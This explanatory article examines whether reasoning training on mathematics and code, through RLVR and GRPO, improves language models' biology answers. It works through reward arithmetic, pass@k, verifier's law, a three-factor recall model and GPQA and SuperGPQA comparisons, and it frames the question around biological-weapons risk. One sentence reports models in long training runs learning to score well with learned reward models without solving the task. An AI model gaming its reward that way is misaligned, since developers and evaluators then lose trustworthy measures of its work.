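# Transfer of reasoning gains from mathematics and code training to biology question answering

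## Reasoning training with checkable answers, and how biology questions differ

Reasoning training is a late stage in developing a large language model. The model answers the same problems many times, a computer program marks each answer right or wrong, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make right answers more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark. Models trained this way also tend to score higher on biology and chemistry questions.

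The scores alone are not enough to determine how much of that rise the mathematics and code training caused, or by what mechanism. The answer affects whether such training lets knowledge relevant to biological weapons advance even when it includes no laboratory results.

### Pretraining, post-training and chain of thought

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) so that the model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. The result is a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its reasoning training, reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. A base model's parameters encode many facts from its training text, including facts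 about biology, and these facts are its stored knowledge.

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. In one standard form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or a stronger model write good responses to a set of prompts, and the optimizer raises the probability of each token in those responses. Because the responses come from outside the model, SFT can teach it new facts, but it can also pass on gaps in the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written solutions often omit the steps in which a solver checks and reconsiders, and that training on these solutions first may keep a model from finding such steps by trial and error.

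A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer chain lets the model do more computation on the problem and record intermediate results.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves these chains without supplying any examples of them. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on the post-training of open models, introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots scored responses with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that checks the response. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this method to its base model without SFT beforehand. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required layout, not on the reasoning itself. Over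 10,400 training steps, the chains lengthened to hundreds or thousands of tokens and began to include checking and backtracking. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### One step of GRPO

RLVR commonly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network about the same size as the model to estimate how good an answer should be on average. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem.

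One step begins with sampling a group of answers to a problem, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. In RLVR the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model samples eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each correct answer lies 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The optimizer raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages.

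| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer equally whether its argument is good or bad, and it favours sound reasoning only over many samples, because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often. Two further terms keep the changes small. One caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

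If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The problem then provides no training signal in that step, however instructive its solution might be, because GRPO never shows the model the solution.

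Such groups are common. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used the recorded success rates of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, to calculate how often this would happen on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. At a group size of eight, 44% of problems would give no signal. At 64, the figure would be 17%, and no group size could bring it below 11.2%, the share of problems that the model had got right every time or wrong every time. These calculations assume a fixed model, whereas success rates change during real training. A variant of the algorithm, *DAPO* (2025), discards the unanimous groups and samples more problems to replace them.

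RLVR reinforces correct answers that the model already produces some of the time. As the model improves, it can start to solve problems that it always failed before, and those problems then provide a training signal. But if a problem requires a fact that the model does not store and cannot derive or guess, every sample fails and there is nothing to reinforce.

SFT doesn't have this limit, because its examples can contain the missing fact. It gives every example the same positive weight, whereas GRPO's weights depend on the outcome and are negative for wrong answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by training models on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, they had a larger model write solutions, kept those with the correct final answer, and trained a smaller model to reproduce them. For reinforcement learning,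 they gave GRPO only the reference answers. Because the problems are the same, any difference between the resulting models on science questions reflects the method and the larger model's solutions.

Training a model on mathematics can change how it answers science questions because the model uses the same parameters for every subject. An update that makes a correct algebra solution more likely also slightly changes how the model responds to an immunology question. Transfer is a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another, and it can be a gain or a loss.

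### Checking a calculation, a program and a biological claim

For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek required its model to put the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. The 26,000 mathematics questions listed in *DeepSeek-R1* all ask for a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are difficult to check automatically.

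For a program, the checker runs the code on test inputs and checks the results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that this is better than comparing the program's text with a reference solution, because a correct program can take many forms and a wrong one can look much like the solution. Their collection of 164 problems has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. An incorrect program can still pass all the tests for its problem, although any program that fails one is incorrect.

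Mathematics training also relies on existing answers, which someone had to work out. Biology differs in how much work each additional answer takes. When DeepSeek lacked test cases for its programming problems, it produced them almost entirely by computer. An earlier model wrote programs to generate the cases, and DeepSeek discarded those on which known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed flaws in incorrect solutions.

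A computer cannot check a new biological claim this way. No agreed set of rules lets it derive, for example, whether switching off a certain gene slows the growth of a certain cell line, so someone has to grow the cells. *rbio1*, a paper by Istrate, Milletari and colleagues from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, says that biology lacks exact rules for verification on a large scale, and that laboratory experiments are slow and costly and do not scale with computation. An RLVR run could require a very large number of them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of its 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers. Answers to the same question could share an experiment, but the run passed through its question set only 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. Even with only one experiment per question, a biology run of that size would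 need about 208,000 experiments. This is one reason to expect skills with checkable answers to advance fastest.

It does not follow that RLVR has to leave biology alone. Two kinds of reward are possible:

- An experimental reward comes from the result of a new laboratory experiment, which someone carries out to score the model's answer.
- A published-answer reward comes from a comparison with an answer already in the literature or in an existing dataset, such as the key to an examination.

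A laboratory measurement already in a database counts as a published answer, because training on it adds no new observation. Rewarding a model for matching published answers can move its answers towards what biologists have already found. The reward cannot confirm a claim that nobody has tested, though a model that reasons well from known facts may still reach untested claims that are true.

Developers reward models for matching published answers, which requires no laboratory work. Alongside mathematics and code, the reinforcement-learning data in *DeepSeek-R1* include 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 30.7% of them in biology and 46.5% in chemistry. The model received a reward of 1 for choosing the right option on each of the nearly 7,000 biology questions, so its biology scores cannot be attributed simply to transfer from mathematics and code. The paper reports no rewards based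 on experiments and mentions using biological or chemical reagents to validate answers in the real world only as a future direction.

Istrate and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They based the reward on predictions from a biological world model, a network that predicts how cells behave, instead of on experiments. In one version, which Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* describes for general readers, the language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether two genes are likely to be active together. When the world model's prediction is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in its reasoning training for a related reason. It had observed that models in long training runs find ways to score well with them without solving the task.

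### What the tests measure

Most of these biology tests are closed-book, meaning the model must answer from stored knowledge, without documents or web search. A model may answer wrongly because it has not stored a fact it needs, because it has stored the fact but fails to recall it, or because it recalls everything it needs but draws the wrong conclusion, which is a failure of inference. Reasoning training could plausibly reduce failures of recall and inference without adding to the model's stored knowledge of biology. A single accuracy figure does not separate these causes.

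Many of these tests are also multiple-choice, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which developers often report scores. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model that cannot name the right protein may still recognise it in a list or reach it by ruling out the others, and blind guessing among four options scores 25%. Guessing also affects training. When a model can only guess at a four-option question, a group of eight answers will contain at least one correct answer about 90% of the time, so GRPO gets a signal where an open question would have given none. Some of that signal rewards luck. Repeated training on the same question can also teach the model which option is right, so it can learn a published fact through the reward.

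Researchers often want to know what a model can do in several attempts as well as in one. They use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random k of the n include a correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. In the earlier example, two of the eight answers were correct, so pass@1 is 2/8, or 25%. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to choose four answers from the eight and 15 ways to choose four from the six wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

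Pass@1 can be much lower than pass@100. Chen and colleagues' model solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when it had 100 samples and only one had to be correct. A high pass@100 with a low pass@1 means that the model can produce correct answers but does so unreliably. GRPO can make those correct answers more frequent. If reasoning training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k unchanged, it most likely made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and let it solve few new ones.

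That reading works best for code and for mathematics with numerical answers, where lucky guesses are rare. On a test with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@16 of 99%. Pass@k at large k therefore provides almost no evidence of knowledge on multiple-choice biology questions unless evaluators also examine the reasoning or remove the options.

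## The argument that biology knowledge can advance without laboratory feedback

The argument is that skills learned on mathematics and code transfer to biology, so a model can improve at biology even though nobody runs an experiment to train it. The opposing argument is that skills improve fastest where answers are easy to check, so weapons-relevant biology should lag behind mathematics and programming because new biological claims need laboratory work.

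### Why biology might lag

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that solving a task and checking the solution can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Some tasks are harder to check than to attempt. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

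Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and biology questions differ widely in how many of them they have:

| Property | Mathematics problem with a known answer | Untested prediction about a cell | Biology exam question with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
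| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes | Usually, once results are in | Yes |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, often days or weeks | Yes |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only as many as laboratories can handle | Yes |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, for the final answer | Less closely, because measurements are noisy | Yes, apart from lucky guesses and errors in the key |
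| Answers can be ranked from better to worse | No, only right or wrong | Often, if the prediction is a number | No, only right or wrong |

The exam question is about as easy to check as the mathematics problem because biologists did the slow research beforehand. Wei makes the same point about answer keys in general, which can make a task much easier to check because the research was done in advance. His law therefore predicts slow progress on claims that nobody has tested, but not on questions that biologists have already answered.

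The evidence for the law is weaker than its name implies. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. But he says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and can't tell how much slower progress on them would have been. His explanation of the mechanism is more convincing. Quick and accurate checks let an optimizer make many updates, each with a strong signal.

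In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, considers how far a model can practise a task. Practice requires an environment in which the model can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. He expects models to lag on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense, which would include much laboratory work. He says a model might still learn a task it can't practise by imitating examples, which he considers a weaker method, or by generalizing from its other training. The transfer argument relies on generalization, which Karpathy treats as a matter of hope.

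In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic and a former biologist, explains that biological claims are slow to test because cells and animals run at a fixed speed. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human studies often take years. Researchers often have to run experiments in sequence because each builds on the last, so adding laboratories doesn't remove the delay. Good data are also scarce because many other processes in a cell obscure the effect a biologist wants to measure. *Levers for Biological Progress*, an Asimov Press essay responding to Amodei, also concludes that compressing 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 would require much faster experiments and better datasets.

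These limits apply to discovering new facts, so they don't slow a model already trained on published findings. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly says that language models can't run experiments to create new empirical knowledge, but can bring together published findings that a person would struggle to assemble through a search engine.

Some biological checks also take little computation. The two strands of DNA pair by fixed rules, so a program can check a proposed complementary strand one position at a time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes experiments on this task and a harder one, in which a proposed protein-coding stretch of DNA can pass several quick checks and fail only on a longer scan. Developers could build rewards for such tasks without a laboratory. The rewards would train a model to manipulate sequences correctly,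 but would not test its claims about what those sequences do in an organism.

Models' biology skills could also improve more slowly than their mathematics skills every year and still reach a level that matters for misuse.

### The premises of the transfer argument

The transfer argument has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. A base model stores many of the published facts that biology questions require, but it often fails to recall them or draws the wrong conclusion from them. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, reports that models often struggle to retrieve relevant information from their parameters unless an expert prompts them to reason in that direction. Researchers could confirm the premise by finding many questions that a model gets wrong even though other prompts show that it has stored every fact it needs. If almost all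 wrong answers came from facts that the model had never stored, the premise would be false.

2. Training on mathematics and code strengthens skills that also work in other subjects. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy wrote that models trained with RLVR learn to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth while working them out. A biologist needs those habits too, but a model may not apply them outside the subjects it practised. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, contrasts models' great ability in code and mathematics with their poor judgement about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. The premise would gain support if a model trained only on mathematics and code began to catch its own errors on biology questions. It would lose support if the training had only taught the model to finish its answers in the expected format. Researchers can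 test for that by showing the base model a few correctly formatted examples and seeing whether its score rises as much.

3. These skills make answers to biology questions more accurate. The most direct test is to train a base model on mathematics and code alone, then compare its biology scores before and after. A rise on questions that involve no calculation would confirm the premise. No rise, a fall, or a rise only on questions that involve calculation would count against it. Scores of released models are weaker evidence, because developers such as DeepSeek also train on biology questions.

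4. The improvement extends to biology relevant to weapons. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that virology is part of science and engineering, so models that reach PhD-level competence in those fields should be expected to reach it in virology. But scores in different subjects could rise together because newer models are larger and have read more text, without training in one subject helping another. Better evidence would be a gain on dual-use tests in the same before-and-after comparison. The premise would fail if general biology scores rose and dual-use scores did not, which could happen if the developer had removed the relevant texts from pretraining.

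5. More accurate answers let people accomplish more. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that this depends on what makes the work hard. AI changes the picture significantly if the hard part is finding information, and much less if it is carrying out procedures that require feel and years of practice. Test scores can't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach the top of public benchmarks, and that these benchmarks almost always omit many real-world complexities. Researchers need trials that compare people working with a model and people working without it. If enough trials found no meaningful difference, the premise would be false for those models and tasks.

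Without the fifth premise, the argument supports only the conclusion that models' answers to weapons-relevant questions can improve without experimental reward. It doesn't show that anyone achieves more by using those answers. Transfer can also be partial. If mathematics training helps only with questions that involve calculation, the conclusion holds only for those questions.

In early 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that models already generalize substantially from tasks that developers can verify to tasks that they can't. He cited no measurements in that exchange, and his company sells such models. He still had "fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that are hard to verify, including scientific discoveries on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If progress fell short, he said, models would do all the verifiable tasks and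 many of those skills would generalize, but not completely.

### Published facts, their application and new facts

How much transfer could achieve depends on the kind of knowledge a question requires. Suppose a student's yeast culture stops growing although plenty of sugar is left. Published research shows that yeast turns sugar into alcohol and that too much alcohol slows its growth. Someone applying these facts would suspect alcohol rather than starvation and suggest a measurement to distinguish the two. But perhaps nobody has tested whether switching off a particular gene would help this strain tolerate more alcohol, in which case the answer would be a new fact about the organism.

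Transfer could help a model recall published facts. A model may have read about yeast and alcohol many times and still not mention alcohol when asked about a stalled culture. If it writes a chain of thought, it might first list what yeast consumes and produces. The word "alcohol" is then part of its input, which makes facts about alcohol and growth more likely to follow. A model that has learned from mathematics to write out intermediate steps could do this without an expert's prompt, even if its training added no new facts about yeast. Later experiments on recall test whether this happens.

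Applying knowledge also requires inference. To diagnose the culture, the model has to consider several causes, work out what each would produce, and reject those that conflict with the observations. Testing possible solutions to an equation involves similar steps, so a benefit from mathematics training seems most plausible here. However, the model may lack a fact it needs for the diagnosis if the culture failed because of something the student did by hand and never described, or because of a trick that laboratories teach only in person.

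Neither kind of improvement needs a reward from new experiments, because biologists have already run the relevant ones. Their results reached the model through pretraining, so mathematics training only has to help it use them. Developers can also train the model directly on published answers, but that is a separate cause of improvement.

Whether better reasoning can find new facts depends on whether existing data already imply them. Sometimes they do, and nobody has made the connection. Amodei's example is CRISPR, which began as part of the bacterial immune system. He writes that it had been known since the 1980s, but that people took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. This example gives the argument limited support, because biologists reported the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but did not demonstrate their role in immunity until 2007. For much of that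 time, a better reasoner would have lacked important data. Whoever first thought of using CRISPR to edit genes also needed an experiment to show that it worked.

Statistical patterns in existing data can also imply an answer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, learned from structures that laboratories had already determined. According to Transformer, it has since predicted more than 200 million, whereas finding a single structure by experiment used to take months or years. Biohub proposes a similar use for its rBio model, which predicts the results of cell experiments to help scientists decide which are worth running. Both systems learned from biological data or from models built on it. They show that people can learn more from existing measurements than they have so far, but not that mathematics training helps a language model extract that knowledge.

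When the data fit several answers, better reasoning can't reliably choose among them. Suppose switching off yeast genes similar to an untested one raised alcohol tolerance in 70% of cases, and nothing else known about the untested gene sets it apart. A model that uses this evidence perfectly will predict higher tolerance and be right about 70% of the time. More reasoning won't improve on that, but an experiment could settle the question. Amodei describes particle physicists in the same position, with many ingenious theories and too little data to decide between them.

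What a model learns in training may fail to carry over to new problems more often in biology than in mathematics. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, observe that many unfamiliar problems in mathematics and code keep the structure of the training problems even when the surface details change. Unfamiliar species, diseases and molecular pathways often involve different mechanisms. For example, a finding about one yeast gene may not apply to another, whereas a method for solving one type of equation works on other equations of that type.

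### A three-factor model

A simple calculation shows how much a model could gain without learning any new facts. Take an open question that depends on one published fact. To answer correctly, the model must have stored the fact, recall it when asked, and use it correctly:

P(correct) = P(stored) × P(recalled, if stored) × P(used correctly, if recalled)

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their product is 0.336, so the model answers about 34% of such questions correctly. Suppose that reasoning training raises recall to 0.8 and correct use to 0.9 and leaves storage unchanged. The product becomes 0.576, or about 58%. For 1,000 questions, the results would be:

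| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not stored the fact | 200 | 200 |
| It has stored the fact but does not recall it | 240 | 160 |
| It recalls the fact but uses it wrongly | 224 | 64 |
| It answers correctly | 336 | 576 |

The number of correct answers rises by 71%, although the model has stored no new biology facts. Most of the gain comes from better use of facts. Improving use alone would raise accuracy to about 50%, while improving recall alone would raise it to only 38%. Even with perfect recall and use, accuracy can't exceed 80%, because the model has not stored the facts behind the other 200 questions. Those questions make up 30% of the errors before training and 47% afterwards, so further gains in reasoning could correct fewer errors.

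Practical problems often require several facts. If a problem needs three, and the model stores and recalls each independently with the same probabilities, accuracy more than doubles, from about 11% to 24%, but the ceiling falls to 0.8³, or about 51%. Reasoning training could therefore produce a large relative improvement on complex problems and still leave the model unable to solve many of them.

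The calculation assumes that the set of facts stored in the model is fixed, but training on published biology answers could add facts, and heavy training on mathematics could damage existing ones. The calculation also assumes that newly recalled facts are as easy to use as those the model could already recall. If the new ones are more obscure, correct use may improve by less than calculated.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions can raise accuracy above the ceiling for open questions. Suppose that the model guesses at random among four options whenever it lacks a fact, fails to recall it or misuses it. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 68%, a smaller gain than on open questions, and the ceiling is 85% instead of 80%. Real guesses need not be random, since a model can use other facts to rule out some options, or consistently choose a wrong option by repeating the same mistake.

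A model can also derive facts it has not stored. Its training data may not include the location of a certain yeast protein, but the model could use stored facts about similar proteins to infer that it sits in the cell membrane. If better reasoning lets the model derive a quarter of the missing facts, the ceiling rises from 80% to 85% without any new data.

A search tool raises the limit on performance further because the model can use published facts it hasn't stored, as long as it finds a reliable source, recognises the relevant passage and uses it correctly. The limit then depends on what biologists have published and what the model can reach, so a closed-book score can underestimate how well the same model would do with access to the literature.

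## Biology and chemistry scores of released models before and after reasoning training

Comparing a developer's models from before and after it introduced reasoning training is the quickest way to check the third premise, that better reasoning makes answers to biology questions more accurate. OpenAI published such scores with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek did the same in January 2025. Science scores rose in both cases. The cause is harder to establish because the models differ in more than their reasoning training, and the test that developers most often report has very few biology questions.

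### GPQA and its 19 biology questions

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, chemistry and physics. According to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a public library of test code, people at PhD level answer 65% of the questions in their own field correctly. LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI tests, lists a score of 34% for skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The questions cover general science, unlike those in dual-use tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, discussed in a later section.

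Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Epoch AI describes as higher in quality and more challenging. Readers can work out the number of Diamond questions in each subject from the appendix of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). For one of its measures, OpenAI sampled 64 answers to each question and marked only the most common one. Each question then counts as right or wrong, so a subject's score must be a whole number of correct answers divided by its number of questions. The three biology scores, 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%, match 12, 14 and 13 out of 19. The chemistry scores fit 93 questions and the physics scores fit 86, which brings the total to 198.

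Each of the 19 biology questions is worth 5.3 percentage points. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error, is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/19) = 0.105, or about 10 points, so a model that would answer 70% of a large pool of similar questions could easily score 60% or 80% on these 19. Sampling each answer many times removes some of this error, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. The same formula gives a standard error of about 5 points for chemistry and for physics.

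### GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1

OpenAI compared o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, its existing chat model. The scores are for a single answer (pass@1).

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain from GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 7.6 points |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 24.5 points |
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 33.3 points |
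| All | 198 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 26.7 points |

Biology gained least, with its error rate falling by 20%, compared with 41% in chemistry and 82% in physics. GPT-4o started from almost the same score in biology as in physics, so biology's smaller gain compared with physics isn't due to having less room to improve.

The most common of 64 answers tells a similar story. GPT-4o got 12 of the 19 biology questions right by this measure, o1-preview 14 and o1 13. In chemistry the count rose from 40 for GPT-4o to 61 for o1, and in physics from 59 to 81. (OpenAI's overall figure for o1-preview on this measure, 78.3%, doesn't match its subject scores, which imply 74.2%.)

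The gains in chemistry and physics are several times larger than their standard errors, but the gain in biology is only about half of its standard error. That standard error is about 15 points, assuming the errors in the two models' scores are independent. The physics gain exceeds the biology gain by 26 points, with a standard error of about 17. Both models answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but 19 questions are too few to establish that biology gained less, or that it gained at all.

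Extra attempts alone would not have raised GPT-4o to o1's overall score. GPT-4o's most common answer out of 64 was right on 56.1% of the questions, while o1 got 77.3% right with one answer per question. In biology the gap was much smaller, with GPT-4o at 63.2% and o1 at 69.2%.

OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report that Human Progress quotes. OpenAI announced that o1 had surpassed them, but said this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects. The lead came from physics, while o1's biology score was level with the experts' overall score and its chemistry score was lower than that.

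### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 all come from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they have the same size and pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* reports GPQA Diamond scores of 59.1% for V3, 75.8% for R1-Zero and 71.5% for R1. The gain from V3 to R1 is equivalent to about 25 questions. DeepSeek did not publish these scores by subject. Fewer than a tenth of the questions are about biology, so the scores mostly reflect chemistry and physics.

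However, DeepSeek post-trained V3 and R1 separately, so V3 is not an earlier stage of R1. Two intermediate versions of R1, Dev1 and Dev2, come closer to a before-and-after pair. DeepSeek made Dev1 by supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples, and Dev2 by applying reinforcement learning to Dev1.

| Test | Dev1, before reinforcement learning | Dev2, after it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0% | 74.0% |
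| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8% | 28.2% |

The gain from this stage on GPQA was only 4.6 points, or about nine questions, which is roughly one standard error. Dev1 had already learned from examples of long reasoning, so much of the improvement over V3 may have come before reinforcement learning began.

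SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts and offers no answer options. R1-Zero also outscored its base model on this test, by 30.3% to 20.1%. Practice at algebra doesn't supply such facts, so the models probably recalled more of what they had already stored. But on a similar test in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%, so reasoning training doesn't reliably improve factual answers in every language or over every starting model.

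### SuperGPQA

*SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 26,529 questions in 285 subfields, including 1,120 in biology and 1,769 in chemistry. A biology score of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 10 on GPQA. The questions have 9.67 options on average, so guessing scores about 10%.

Du and colleagues also recorded the share of questions in each discipline that require calculation or formal reasoning, so readers can check whether DeepSeek-R1 gained only where mathematical skill is directly useful.

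| Discipline | Questions | Share requiring calculation | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 66.3% | 48.3% | 63.7% | 15.4 points |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 55.4% | 47.2% | 63.1% | 15.9 points |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 3.3% | 46.1% | 59.9% | 13.8 points |
| Agronomy | 485 | 1.4% | 41.2% | 54.4% | 13.2 points |
| Law | 656 | 0.5% | 51.1% | 65.2% | 14.2 points |
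| History | 674 | 1.0% | 47.2% | 55.2% | 8.0 points |

Biology supplies only 11% of the questions in the science row, so that row is weak evidence about biology. The 15.4-point gain in the table could have come from an average gain of 17.4 points in the other sciences and none in biology. Medicine and agronomy are closer to biology, since medicine here includes immunology, pathology and pharmacology, and agronomy includes crop science and veterinary medicine. Almost none of the questions in these two fields involve calculation, yet their scores rose nearly as much as the science score. The medicine gain is about ten times its standard error.

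This is the best evidence among the released-model scores that R1's improvement extends to questions about living things and doesn't depend on calculation, but it doesn't show that mathematics and code training caused it. Du and colleagues also let reasoning models write up to 32,000 tokens and other models only 4,000. The lower limit may have cut off some of V3's longer answers, which would affect long calculations more than medical questions.

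R1 improved most over V3 on the questions that Du and colleagues rated hard, scoring 56.9% against V3's 33.9%. On easy questions, R1 scored 63.6% and V3 scored 55.6%. Du and colleagues consider the hard questions a test of reasoning and the others more a test of factual knowledge. The larger gain on hard questions fits the idea that reasoning training mainly improves the use of facts, but hard questions are also more common in science and engineering, where calculation matters most.

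### GPQA scores in 2026

By 2026, top scores on GPQA Diamond left little room for improvement. Developers reported the three highest scores on There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* page, which collects published results: 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March, 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. The gap between the first and third is less than half a question. The independent results that LabIndex lists for June are similar, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.1%. LabIndex also lists an accuracy of 81.3% for the experts who checked the Diamond questions, higher than the figure for the people OpenAI recruited.

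Flaws in the test may account for some of the remaining errors. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, for instance because the answer key is wrong. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 94% (92% + 2%), and the best models already score that high. A developer could now make a model much better at biology without noticeably changing its GPQA score, so the older comparisons are more informative than the latest ones.

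### Other differences between the models

#### Model size and stored knowledge

OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4o or o1, or whether they share a base model. A larger model can store more facts, which affects science scores more than mathematics scores. DeepSeek's distilled models show how much, because DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models of different sizes, from 1.5 billion parameters upwards, on the same training examples. It prepared these examples, about 800,000 in total, with the help of its reasoning models.

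| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not disclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but 16 points lower on GPQA. The 7-billion-parameter model scored six times as high in mathematics but matched GPT-4o in science. Strong mathematical skill evidently doesn't make up for all of a small model's weaknesses in science. The two smallest models started from versions specialised in mathematics, which may exaggerate the gap between their mathematics and science results.

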